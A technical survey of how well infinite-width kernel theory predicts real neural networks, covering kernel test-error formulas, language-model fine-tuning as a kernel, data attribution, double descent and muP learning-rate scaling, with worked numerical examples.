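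Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that missing feature learning isn't a sufficient explanation. An infinitely wide layer of random units already contains every feature that training could have produced, so the last layer only has to pick out the good ones. Write the network's output as

f(x) = ∫ ρ(ω) g(x; ω) M(ω) dω

where ω stands for the weights behind one hidden unit, ρ for how densely the units are spread over the possible weights, g for the unit's output, and M for its weight in the last layer. Training that moves the hidden weights changes ρ. Since ρ and M enter only as a product, a suitable change in M has the same effect. Twice as many units near a useful feature, for example, do the same as doubling the last-layer weights of the units already there.

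The argument shows that a frozen infinite network can represent whatever a trained one can, but not that gradient descent will find the same function from limited data. Sernau replies that gradient descent on the last layer can also achieve any improvement in the loss, but this refers to the training loss. A network can fit its training set and still generalize badly, as in the teacher–student experiments of Chizat and colleagues.

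His experiment provides stronger evidence. He trained a six-layer transformer on web text for 40,000 steps and varied only the MLPs, the blocks of ordinary hidden units between the attention layers. He trained them normally in one version, froze their first layer in another, and replaced them in the other two with either a standard kernel that imitates SGD or a kernel that imitates Adam. Real Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's own gradient history, but the kernel version uses an average over all the units, which still makes sense at infinite width. The standard kernel ended with a higher loss than the frozen MLP. Feature learning in those blocks can't explain the difference, because neither version allows it. The Adam-like kernel closely tracked the frozen MLP across a wide range of widths, which suggests that the difference came from the optimizer.

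Sernau calls this validation "cursory". The Adam-like kernel matched the frozen MLP but not the normally trained one, and he leaves to future work whether the two converge at large width. He also replaced only the MLPs, so the attention layers could still learn features. His kernel freezes everything below the last layer and so includes only that layer's contribution, whereas the full NTK includes a contribution from every layer. This may matter little in practice, since Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that the last-layer kernel usually did slightly better than the full one on images.

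The optimizer can't explain the results on CIFAR-10, because both comparisons with exact kernels trained the finite networks with SGD, as the kernel theory assumes, and the deeper pooled networks still beat the kernels. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the optimizer and feature learning overlap as explanations. Adam gave the lowest error in their test, but SGD with large steps also beat the lazy model, and the kernel changed in both cases. The optimizer mattered in that test at least partly because it determined whether the network learned features.

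### The theorem, the networks and the limit

None of these experiments contradicts the theorem. Arora and colleagues proved a finite-width version, in which a fully connected network trained to the end comes within any chosen distance of the kernel's prediction if its width exceeds some polynomial in the number of training examples, the depth and the inverse of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. The practical networks here had at most a few thousand units or channels per layer and often tens of thousands of training examples, and many used learning rates or weight decay that the theorems exclude. The predictions improved when researchers came closer to the theorems' conditions by training very wide networks on easy data.

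The experiments show that the theorem does not describe ordinary convolutional networks, whose outputs, accuracy and response to width all differ from the kernel's. The evidence supports the theorem for fully connected networks in the base case, where the average of 64 networks matched the kernel's accuracy.

The choice of the lazy limit is also questionable, and making the networks wider doesn't fix the problem. In the 2020 study, the accuracy of pooled networks rose steadily with width, yet the infinite-width kernel scored lower than a network with 512 channels. If the theorem extends to these networks, then under its conditions their accuracy must eventually fall as they widen further. Because the limit performs worse than the networks it approximates, it lacks something that helps them. This objection applies to the lazy limit, not to infinite width in general. Wenger and colleagues restrict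 their conclusions in the same way, and did not test muP, whose limit keeps feature learning.

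## What does the kernel theory still predict correctly?

Kernel theory can predict the test error of kernel regression from the kernel's eigenvalues and a description of the target, and its formula has worked well on real images. The formula applies to a real network only if the network stays close to its linearized model, and ordinary image networks often behave differently from their kernels. Researchers have argued that language models do stay close to their linearized models during fine-tuning, and they use the same approximation to trace predictions back to training examples.

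### The formula for test error

A kernel and a distribution of inputs together determine a set of basic functions φᵢ, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ:

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′)

The target is a mixture of these functions, f = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ, and the coefficient vᵢ says how much of component i it contains. Suppose the model trains on n examples with a ridge δ, a constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix so that the model doesn't fit its examples exactly. It then learns component i to the degree

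Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

where 0 means not at all and 1 means fully. The threshold κ is the number that makes the budget balance:

Σᵢ Lᵢ + δ/κ = n

The expected squared error on new data is then

E = n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²]

where ε² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The bracket adds up what the model fails to learn and the noise. The multiplier in front accounts for the luck of the draw, since different training sets lead to different predictions.

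*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proved that the budget rule is exact. Without a ridge, the degrees of learning over any complete set of components add up to n, so a kernel that does better on some targets must do worse on others. The formula for E is not rigorous. It assumes the eigenfunctions' values are independent Gaussian random numbers, and it becomes exact only in a limit of many examples and many components. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) had already derived an equivalent formula with methods from statistical physics.

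Four components are far too few for accuracy, but they show the arithmetic. Let the eigenvalues be 4, 1, 1 and 0.25, with no ridge:

| | Two examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold κ | 1 | 0.267 |
| Learned, λ = 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Learned, λ = 1 (each of two) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Learned, λ = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Multiplier | 2.44 | 4.68 |

Suppose v² is 0.9 for the component with λ = 4 and 0.1 for the one with λ = 0.25. With two examples, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.1, and the test error is 0.24, compared with 1 for a model that always answers zero. The λ = 0.25 component causes almost two-thirds of this error because the model has hardly learned it. A third example lowers the error to 0.14.

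Noise in the labels can reverse that improvement. With ε² = 0.1, adding the third example raises the error from 0.49 to 0.61, because the multiplier nearly doubles. The same mechanism causes the peak in test error covered in the next section. At three examples, a ridge of 1 brings κ back to 1 and cuts the error with noisy labels to 0.33, though it raises the noise-free error slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16.

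### Tests on images

Canatar and colleagues applied the formula to the NTK of a two-layer network on two handwritten-digit tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The measured errors, averaged over 50 trials, closely followed the predicted curves. The error fell faster for 0s and 1s because that target had more of its weight in the components with large eigenvalues. The eigenvalues themselves were nearly the same for both tasks. The formula was equally accurate for a Gaussian kernel on digits and on CIFAR-10, including the peak in error caused by added label noise. It predicted the average error well even with only a few training examples, although the error varied a lot between individual training sets of that size.

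Simon and colleagues tested trained networks as well as kernels. The networks were fully connected, with four hidden layers of width 500, and learned to separate two classes of digits or CIFAR-10 images. Both the networks and the exact NTK matched the predicted errors, and in one experiment the agreement held down to a width of 20. These small two-class problems and fully connected networks are a favourable case for the kernel theory. Simon and colleagues did not test larger datasets or convolutional kernels, partly because of the computation required.

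The budget rule also predicts failures. In the parity problem, each input is a setting of d on/off switches, and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of them are on. For any kernel that depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, as the NTK of a fully connected network does, the parity function is among the last to get a share of the budget. When d is odd, such a kernel needs at least 2^(d−1) × (1 − √ε) examples to reach a squared error of ε. With 21 switches and a target error of 0.25, that is 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

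The formula also accounts for an odd result with residual networks. Early in training, the test error of such a network hardly depends on the size of its training set, and the error curves for different sizes separate only once the network begins to fit its examples exactly. In kernel regression, n/δ corresponds to training time. While the ridge term dominates, κ is about δ/n, so the error depends on this ratio and not on n alone. Simon and colleagues reproduced the effect with a kernel on digits. However, they explained the effect after it had been observed, and they compared only the shapes of the curves, on two different datasets.

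The researchers didn't fit a constant to the error curve in any of these tests. But the formula requires the true eigenvalues and target, which they estimated from a large labelled sample. The formula explains why a kernel suits a task, but someone with only a small training set can't use it directly.

### Kernels taken from real networks

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, removed this requirement with generalized cross-validation, an estimator from 1978 that uses only the training data:

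test error ≈ training error / (average of δ/(δ + sᵢ))²

Here sᵢ are the n eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the training examples. If they are 4, 4 and 1 and the ridge is 1, the average is (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2)/3 = 0.3. With a training error of 0.01, the predicted test error is then 0.01/0.3² ≈ 0.11. Wei and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true error under an assumption about random matrices, which mathematicians have verified for some data distributions and expect to hold more widely.

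They also replaced the infinite-width kernel with the kernel of an actual network, computed from its gradients at its current weights. Their networks were residual networks that had already trained on ImageNet and had a fresh output layer. Kernel regression with these gradients came much closer to the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned network than a linear model on its last layer did. The table gives classification errors in per cent. The final column is the correlation between predicted and actual squared error of the kernel model across many training-set sizes and ridges:

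| Dataset and network | Fine-tuned network | Kernel | Last layer only | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 4.3 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 15.9 | 19.0 | 33.9 | 0.996 |
| Flowers-102, 50 layers | 5.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 0.999 |
| Food-101, 101 layers | 15.3 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 0.979 |

Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. They were least accurate when the ridge was small. Two rival estimates did worse. One, based on the size of the fitted weights, predicted higher error where the true error was lower. The other, based on the eigenvalues alone, ranged from good to useless, even though Wei and colleagues had fitted its two constants to the true errors.

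The kernels also showed why pretraining helps. The target lay more in the components with large eigenvalues for a pretrained network than for a random one. This lowered the error even though the pretrained network's eigenvalues fell off more slowly, which made its representation of images higher-dimensional and by itself would raise the error.

These results show that theory can predict the behaviour of the kernel model, a linear model built from a realistic network. They do not concern the fine-tuned network, whose error was still 1.4 to 6 percentage points lower.

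### Curves from raw data statistics

Computing a kernel's eigenvalues numerically takes a large matrix and gives little insight into where they come from. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replaced the computation with an approximate formula. Their approximation treats the data as if they were Gaussian. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials in the data's principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, and the eigenvalues are

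λ = c_d × (the product of the variances of the components in the polynomial's leading term)

where d is the polynomial's degree and c_d depends only on the kernel and the typical length of an input. Suppose two principal components have variances 0.1 and 0.005, and set every c_d to 1. The linear function of the stronger component has eigenvalue 0.1, its square has 0.01, and the linear function of the weaker component has 0.005. Kernel regression therefore learns a curved function of the strong direction before a straight-line function of the weak one.

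Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on three image collections: CIFAR-5m (synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers, and a low-resolution version of ImageNet. For several kernels, including the NTK, the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. The theory also predicted how many examples it takes to reach a given error, including the constant factor, not just the growth rate.

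The predictions still need a description of the target, which the researchers estimated from 80,000 labelled images. They corrected their method after simpler estimates gave curves that were far off for real labels. Some kernels, including the NTK, also needed preprocessing that evened out the variances of the data and gave every image the same length. The approximation broke down with narrow kernels and with data that weren't "Gaussian enough". It worked worse on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10, and worse still on a table of mushroom characteristics.

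In one experiment outside the kernel regime, the kernel theory predicted the order of learning but not its timing. Karkada and colleagues trained networks under muP, where features change, to learn single polynomials on synthetic data and CIFAR-5m. The networks learned the polynomials in the order of the kernel's eigenvalues λ, but in a time proportional to 1/√λ rather than the lazy regime's 1/λ. A component with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long instead of 100 times. Karkada and colleagues measured the exponent of one half rather than deriving it from theory.

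### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a new task, often with very little data. It may be lazy even though the original training was not. The neglected curvature is proportional to the starting error |f − y| in the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. A model that is nearly right at the start needs only a small adjustment, so its gradients may barely change.

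In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into conditions on the task under which fine-tuning can follow a fixed kernel as the width grows. They studied models pretrained to fill in hidden words. To classify a film review, one can add "It was" and a blank, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". This makes the new task resemble pretraining, and they assume that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve it perfectly. A new output layer with random weights breaks this assumption, because the model then starts out wrong at any width.

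They also needed a different kernel, since people fine-tune language models with Adam. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam moves each weight by about the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. The matching kernel is

K(x, x′) = g(x) · sign(g(x′))

If g(x) = (1, 1) and g(x′) = (3, −0.01), the ordinary NTK is 3 − 0.01 = 2.99, but this kernel is 1 − 1 = 0, because the tiny second component of g(x′) counts as much as the large first one.

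On 14 language tasks, the kernel performed well only with a meaningful prompt. When it did, kernel dynamics could often describe the course of the fine-tuning too. This gives the theory qualified support for short training on small datasets. Malladi and colleagues cite another group's finding that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large, for instance late in training. Current chat models predict the next word instead of filling in a blank, and developers often fine-tune them on far more data, so the evidence doesn't show that their fine-tuning is nearly linear.

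### Tracing a prediction back to its training data

Data attribution asks how a model's answer would change if a particular training example had been missing. Retraining without the example gives the answer directly, but the accurate methods of this kind need thousands of training runs. For a linear model with squared loss, an exact formula does the same job. Removing example i changes the prediction on x by

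−g(x)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g(xᵢ) · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

where G is the table of all the training gradients, rᵢ is the target minus the prediction on example i, and hᵢ = g(xᵢ)ᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹g(xᵢ) measures how strongly the example pulls on its own prediction. Consider a model that gives the same number for every input and trains on the targets 1, 1, 1 and 5. It predicts 2. For the last example r = 3 and h = ¼, so the formula gives a change of −1, and the average of the remaining targets is indeed 1.

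*TRAK* (2023) applies this idea to large networks. It linearizes the trained network, estimates the effect of leaving out each example, and compresses the gradients by random projection, because GᵀG for a network of 100 million weights would otherwise have 10¹⁶ entries. The paper reports that the method is as fast as earlier gradient-based ones and predicts model behaviour much better.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analysed the errors of the three steps separately. The leave-one-out estimate adds almost no error. Linearization adds a substantial error, but it still separates the highly influential examples from those that hardly matter. Projection can add a further significant error, and the method may fail to find the influential examples if it uses too few projected dimensions. The linear approximation is therefore more reliable for picking out the most important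 examples than for measuring exactly how much each one matters.

The formal results hold only when the model has fewer parameters than training examples, because otherwise GᵀG has no inverse. Adding a ridge makes the matrix invertible, but there is still no full theory for models with more parameters than examples, which include many modern networks.

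## Does theory predict the rise and second fall of test error as networks grow?

Neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still perform well on new data, although statistics textbooks imply that such models are far too large. The textbooks teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. Small models have high error from bias because they are too rigid to capture the pattern in the data. Large models have high error from variance because they fit chance features of their training examples, so their predictions would change a lot with a different sample.

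Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, proposed a single curve that covers both observations, in which test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the smallest size at which the model can fit its training data exactly), and then falls again. They named the pattern double descent and found it in decision trees, random-features models and networks with one hidden layer.

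Theorists had a formula for the peak in test error in simple models before anyone tested deep networks systematically. Opper described similar behaviour in 1995, and Advani and Saxe worked out the error of a linear model with random inputs in 2017.

### Why the error peaks

Suppose that each of n training examples has p features, and that the target is a weighted sum of the features plus some noise. Call the true weights β, the noise ε, and the table of features X, with one row per example. To fit the examples exactly, the fitted weights b must satisfy Xb = Xβ + ε. When p = n there is only one solution:

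b = β + X⁻¹ε

A square table of random numbers usually has a direction in which it nearly vanishes, and X⁻¹ greatly magnifies any noise in that direction.

A linear model with true weights (1, 0) gives the correct answer, 1, for two examples with features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). If noise raises the second label to 1.1, the only exact fit is (0, 1), so a noise of 0.1 has shifted all the weight from the first feature to the second. The squared distance between the fitted and true weights is 2, which equals the average squared error on new inputs if the features are independent and have variance 1.

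More data fixes the problem. With a third example that has features (1, −1) and the correct label 1, least squares gives weights of about (1.02, 0.03) and an error of 0.001.

More parameters also help. If we give the same two examples a third feature, with a true weight of zero and values of 1 and −1, infinitely many sets of weights fit both examples exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, (0.50, 0.52, −0.02). The error is 0.53, and almost all of it would remain without the noise, because this solution splits the weight between two nearly identical features. The extra parameter has reduced the variance and added bias.

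Chen and Schaeffer (2021) checked this explanation on random features in *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices*. They measured the condition number, the ratio of the feature table's largest singular value to its smallest. With 100 training points and up to 500 features, the condition number and the test error both peaked at 100 features. They also proved that, for normally distributed data of high enough dimension, the table is well conditioned once the numbers of features and examples differ by a logarithmic factor.

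### The least-squares formula

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, turned the argument into a formula. Let n and p grow together with a fixed ratio γ = p/n, let σ² be the variance of the noise, and let r² be the squared length of β. If the features are independent with variance 1, the error is

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

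Below the threshold, the error is all variance. For Gaussian features it is exactly σ²p/(n − p − 1), where n − p is the number of spare examples that average out the noise. With 100 examples and 90 parameters this gives 10σ², while the large-size formula gives 9σ². Above the threshold, n and p swap places in the variance formula, and bias appears because n examples determine β in only n of its p directions. The shortest solution is zero in the rest, so the bias is r²(1 − n/p) on average.

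With p equal eigenvalues and no ridge, the kernel formula from the previous section reduces to the same expression for γ > 1, with an added σ² term for the noise in the new labels, which Hastie and colleagues leave out.

The table gives the errors for σ² = 1 and r² = 5. The last column shows the error with the best ridge penalty, which in this model is σ²γ/r²:

| Parameters per example, γ | Bias | Variance | Error without ridge | Error with best ridge |
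|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Without a ridge penalty, the error is infinite at γ = 1. It falls to a second minimum at γ = 1.81, then rises towards 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The best ridge penalty removes the peak.

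This version of the theory gives double descent but doesn't explain why bigger networks are better, since the lowest error lies on the small side of the threshold. This happens because r² stays fixed as p grows, so the same signal is spread over more features. Hastie and colleagues obtained a curve more favourable to large models when the model could see only some of the relevant features, because a larger model then misses fewer of them. They also found that when the features are noisy readings of a few hidden variables, the error can keep falling past the threshold and be lowest for an infinitely large model.

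### What random features add

A linear model has one weight per input, so its size can't change without changing the data. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, separated the two by analysing a random-features model, a two-layer network with N hidden units whose first layer stays random:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ s(θᵢ·x/√d)

Here d is the input dimension, s is the nonlinearity, and the θᵢ are frozen random weights. Training adjusts only the aᵢ, with a ridge penalty. They derived the exact test error for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, in the limit where N, n and d grow in fixed proportions.

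Mei and Montanari found that replacing each random unit with a simpler Gaussian one doesn't change the error. In effect, the unit outputs a constant plus c₁(θ·x/√d) + c₂z, where z is fresh random noise. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is about 0.3. The noise term acts as a built-in ridge penalty, which they call self-induced regularization.

The analysis leads to several forecasts:

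- The peak lies at N = n for any number of inputs, and it appears even when the labels contain no noise. Part of the target lies beyond what the random units can fit, and that part has the same effect as noise.
- Label noise makes the peak higher but doesn't move it.
- Past the peak, error keeps falling as N grows. If the signal is strong compared with the noise, the best network is extremely wide and needs almost no ridge.
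- With the ridge tuned at every size, the peak disappears and the error falls steadily with N.

Mei and Montanari found that the formula agreed very closely with simulations on the kind of artificial data it assumes, both with almost no ridge and with a ridge of 0.001.

Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features*, extended this kind of prediction to real data. Their model takes both the cosine and the sine of each random projection, so N projections produce 2N features. With almost no assumptions about the data, they proved that test error peaks at N/n = ½, where the number of features equals the number of training examples, n. They report a close match between predicted and measured errors on several real datasets. The theory's predictions are therefore accurate for this model, in which only the last layer trains.

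Test error can have a further peak as the number of examples n varies, if the network's width N exceeds the number of inputs d. The linear parts of the units span only d directions, so a nearly linear model reaches one threshold at n = d and another at n = N. Strongly nonlinear units have a larger nonlinear part, which acts like noise and smooths out the peak at n = d. Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, attribute this "triple descent" to the degree of nonlinearity.

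Bodin and Macris also calculated the test error at every moment of training. The spike at the threshold takes time to develop, and the error dips first, so stopping early helps. For some settings, the error rises and falls again over a long stretch of training. The derivation rests on some unproved assumptions, which they checked against simulations.

### Trained networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, ran the main experiments on networks in which every layer trains. They used five-layer convolutional networks, 18-layer residual networks and small transformers for translation, and varied the width, the training time and the number of examples. In many runs they also replaced a fixed share of the training labels with random wrong ones. Most of the image networks trained for 4,000 passes through the data with Adam or 500,000 steps with SGD.

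| Data and network | Wrong labels | Peak as width grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (SGD) | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (SGD) | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, residual | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, residual | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | None | Yes | No |
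| Translation, transformer | None | Yes | No |

Test error peaks even without added noise on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and on translation, which supports the prediction that noise isn't necessary for a peak. Nakkiran and colleagues think that label noise only makes the task harder for the network to express, and that the curve would look the same if the wrong labels followed a fixed rule too complicated for the network.

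Whether test error peaks on clean CIFAR-10 depends on the training recipe. The convolutional networks showed a peak with Adam but not with SGD. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports a peak for five-layer convolutional networks on clean CIFAR-10. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), two-layer networks trained on 4,000 handwritten digits showed no peak with clean labels, but did when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

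Label noise raises the peak, as the theory predicts, but it also moves the peak towards wider networks. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this shift, and the 2024 experiments confirm it. The least squares and random features models don't predict it because their threshold depends only on the numbers of features and examples, whereas trained networks need extra width to memorize wrong labels.

The prediction about regularization mostly holds if early stopping is treated as a substitute for the ridge penalty, which is reasonable because the two are closely related in linear models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the peak often vanished when they stopped training each network at its lowest test error, though the residual network on clean CIFAR-100 kept its peak. They also saw double descent in convolutional networks trained with weight decay and 20% wrong labels. This result doesn't contradict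 the theory, which predicts a curve without a peak only when the penalty is tuned separately for each network size.

Surprisingly, the theory predicts that more training data can increase test error. With 100 parameters, the least-squares formula gives an error of 3.5 for 50 examples and about 10.5 for 91. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect in transformers that translate from German to English. At some sizes, a model trained on 18,000 sentences did worse than one trained on 4,000. The effect was weaker in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where training on four times as many images did not reduce test error over a range of widths.

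They also averaged the outputs of several networks, which helped most near the threshold. This fits the variance explanation, since averaging removes the differences between separately trained networks.

Test error can fall, rise and fall again as a single network trains. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tested when this happens in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, averaging over ten seeds for each combination of width and label noise. The effect didn't appear at any width when less than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. Above that level, it was strong at the standard base width of 64 and at 92, but weak or absent at 32. The same study's linear model predicts that the effect disappears again in very large networks. The experiments didn't show this, and it is unclear how wide a network would have to be for this to happen.

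The isotropic least-squares formula also predicts that test error, after its second low point, eventually rises again as a network grows. Deep networks have not shown this in ordinary width sweeps. The closest result is that the infinite-width kernel of Lee and colleagues scored lower than a finite pooled network.

The timing somewhat strengthens the case for the theory. Hastie and colleagues published nine months before Nakkiran and colleagues, and the first version of Mei and Montanari's analysis appeared four months before Nakkiran and colleagues' paper. But the theory matches trained networks only in the shape of the curve. Nobody used the formulas to calculate the height of a trained network's peak or the width at which it would occur.

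### Why the number of parameters is the wrong axis

The convolutional networks give the most direct evidence that the number of parameters doesn't determine where test error peaks. Training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images moved the peak to larger widths, although the number of original images and the number of weights at each width stayed the same. Test error can also rise and fall again while a single network trains, even though its number of weights is constant.

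Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error on average:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with near-zero training error. Training longer raises the EMC, and wrong labels lower it. The paper hypothesizes that any change that raises the EMC will lower test error when the EMC is well below or well above the actual number of training examples. When the two are close, the change may lower or raise test error.

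This hypothesis accounts for all three kinds of experiment, but it is a weaker claim than a formula for the peak. *Deep Double Descent* gives no principled way to choose ε, the training-error threshold, and uses 0.1. It also doesn't specify the width of the critical zone, which depends on the data and the training procedure in ways that weren't fully understood. Finding the effective model complexity (EMC) requires training networks on different amounts of data, so the hypothesis relates two measurements and doesn't predict the location of the peak in advance. In random-features regression, however, the EMC equals the number of features, and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) the measured peak followed the line where the number of features equals the number of training examples.

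Test error does not always peak at the interpolation threshold, the network size at which training error first reaches zero. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and reached this threshold at a base width of 18. With shifted and mirrored images, test error peaked before the threshold. The proposed explanation is that changing the base width changes the model's size in steps too large to locate the peak exactly.

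Critics go further and argue that the second descent comes from how people count complexity. The least-squares model shows what they mean. Past the threshold, the fitted weights still lie in only n directions, one per example, however many features there are. Additional features let the solution become shorter, and a shorter solution is simpler in the sense that ridge regression uses. Hastie and colleagues give its average squared length as r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1. With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the models past the threshold are, from shortest to longest:

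| γ | Squared length of the weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.81 | 4.0 | 3.47 |
| 1.1 | 14.5 | 10.45 |

Above the threshold, the error falls slightly and then rises as the solution gets longer, which is the textbook U-shaped curve. Below the threshold, the error only increases with length. Double descent therefore consists of two ordinary curves joined at the peak, where adding parameters stops making the solution longer and starts making it shorter.

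The objection is sound for linear models, and it removes the supposed conflict with classical statistics. But test error can still rise to a peak when someone widens a network. The estimate based on weight size also failed in Wei and colleagues' tests, so the length of the weight vector isn't a dependable replacement for the parameter count.

### Networks that learn their features

Hastie and colleagues warn that their link to neural networks holds only in the lazy regime, and that learning the features could change some of the behaviour significantly. Later exact results cover networks that are more like trained ones. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2024) studies deep networks with fixed hidden layers. Their weights need not be independent random numbers. They can have structure, as trained weights do, and can depend on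 the weights of earlier layers.

Training then fits only the last layer, by ridge regression. The test error formula needs the covariance of the features, which records how strongly each pair varies together, and the features' relation to the target. For one family of random networks with structured weights, Schröder and colleagues also calculate the covariance from the weight matrices, layer by layer. The prediction is accurate to within a term that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, when n, the number of features and the size of the target's own feature set are comparable.

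Their formula captured the learning curves of some networks trained by gradient descent, but those networks were in the lazy regime. For a network that learns features, the theory can describe how well the last layer will perform once the features exist. It doesn't predict which features training will produce, so it can't predict the network's whole double-descent curve before training.

### Language models that see their data once

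Nakkiran and colleagues trained their transformers to completion on 160,000 to 200,000 sentences. Large language models usually see most of their text once or a few times, and the theory suggests that double descent matters much less for them. Test error peaks only when a model can just fit all its training data, and one pass is rarely enough for that. After one pass, a model's EMC is usually far below the number of examples, and under the hypothesis, larger models and longer training should then both reduce the error.

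A model with 200 billion weights, trained once on 200 billion tokens, need not show the peak in test error that least squares predicts at γ = 1, even though its own γ is 1. The least-squares formula assumes that training continues until the model fits every example as well as it can, and a single pass stops long before that. The calculation by Bodin and Macris points the same way, since the spike takes time to form even in a model at the threshold.

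This is an inference from the hypothesis and smaller experiments, not a measurement on large language models. It also depends on how developers use their data. Training many times on the same limited text raises the EMC and could bring a model closer to the critical zone. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can put a large model well past that zone, because the model can memorize all of them.

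## How should the learning rate change when a network is made wider?

According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), the dominant practice for large models is to use the standard parameterization (SP) with one learning rate for all layers and retune it at each size. The maximal-update parameterization (muP) replaces the retuning with a rule that gives input, hidden and output weights different learning rates. The rule is derived from the infinite-width limit in which features keep changing during training. Yang and Hu introduced muP for SGD in 2020, and *Tensor Programs V* extended it to Adam.

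### Deriving the rule

The aim is to keep the typical size of a layer's activations, and of the change one weight update makes in them, the same at every width. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (Dey, Bergsma and Hestness, 2024) states the aim in this form and derives the Adam rule for hidden weights from it. A simplified version of the argument covers all layers.

Take a hidden layer of width n that receives n inputs xⱼ, each of size about 1. The signal into unit i is

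hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

At initialization, the n terms summed in hᵢ have random signs and mostly cancel, so SP's usual initial weights of size 1/√n (a variance of 1/n) keep hᵢ at a size of about 1.

An update behaves differently because its terms don't cancel. The gradient for Wᵢⱼ on one example is bᵢxⱼ, where bᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to hᵢ. The weight changes in the opposite direction to its gradient, so multiplying the change by xⱼ gives the same sign for every j, and all n terms push hᵢ the same way. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient, so hᵢ shifts by about ηn. At η = 0.001, that is about 0.26 at width 256 and 8.2 at width 8,192. To keep the shift constant, the hidden layer's learning rate must fall as 1/n.

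Adam's learning rate for the input weights can stay the same as the network gets wider, because each first-layer neuron sums over a fixed number of inputs, such as the pixels in an image. The output layer sums over n terms, so its learning rate must also fall as 1/n.

The output layer needs smaller initial weights too. If training changes every hidden activation by about 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, the output changes by n times the typical output weight. SP's weights have size 1/√n, so the output changes by √n. Only weights of size 1/n, which have a variance of 1/n², keep the change at about 1.

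Under SGD, the size of the gradient also matters. The slope bᵢ is about 1/n because it passes back through the output weights. A hidden layer's update then changes hᵢ by η × (1/n) × Σxⱼ², which is about η, so the rate can stay the same as n grows. For the input layer, the sum has a fixed number of terms, so the change is only about η/n and the rate must grow as n. The output layer's gradient is proportional to the hidden activations, with no factor of 1/n, so the change is about ηn and the rate must fall as 1/n.

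Here η is a single master learning rate, and SP's choice appears in brackets where it differs:

| | Input weights and all biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance (weights) | 1/(number of inputs) | 1/n | 1/n² (SP: 1/n) |
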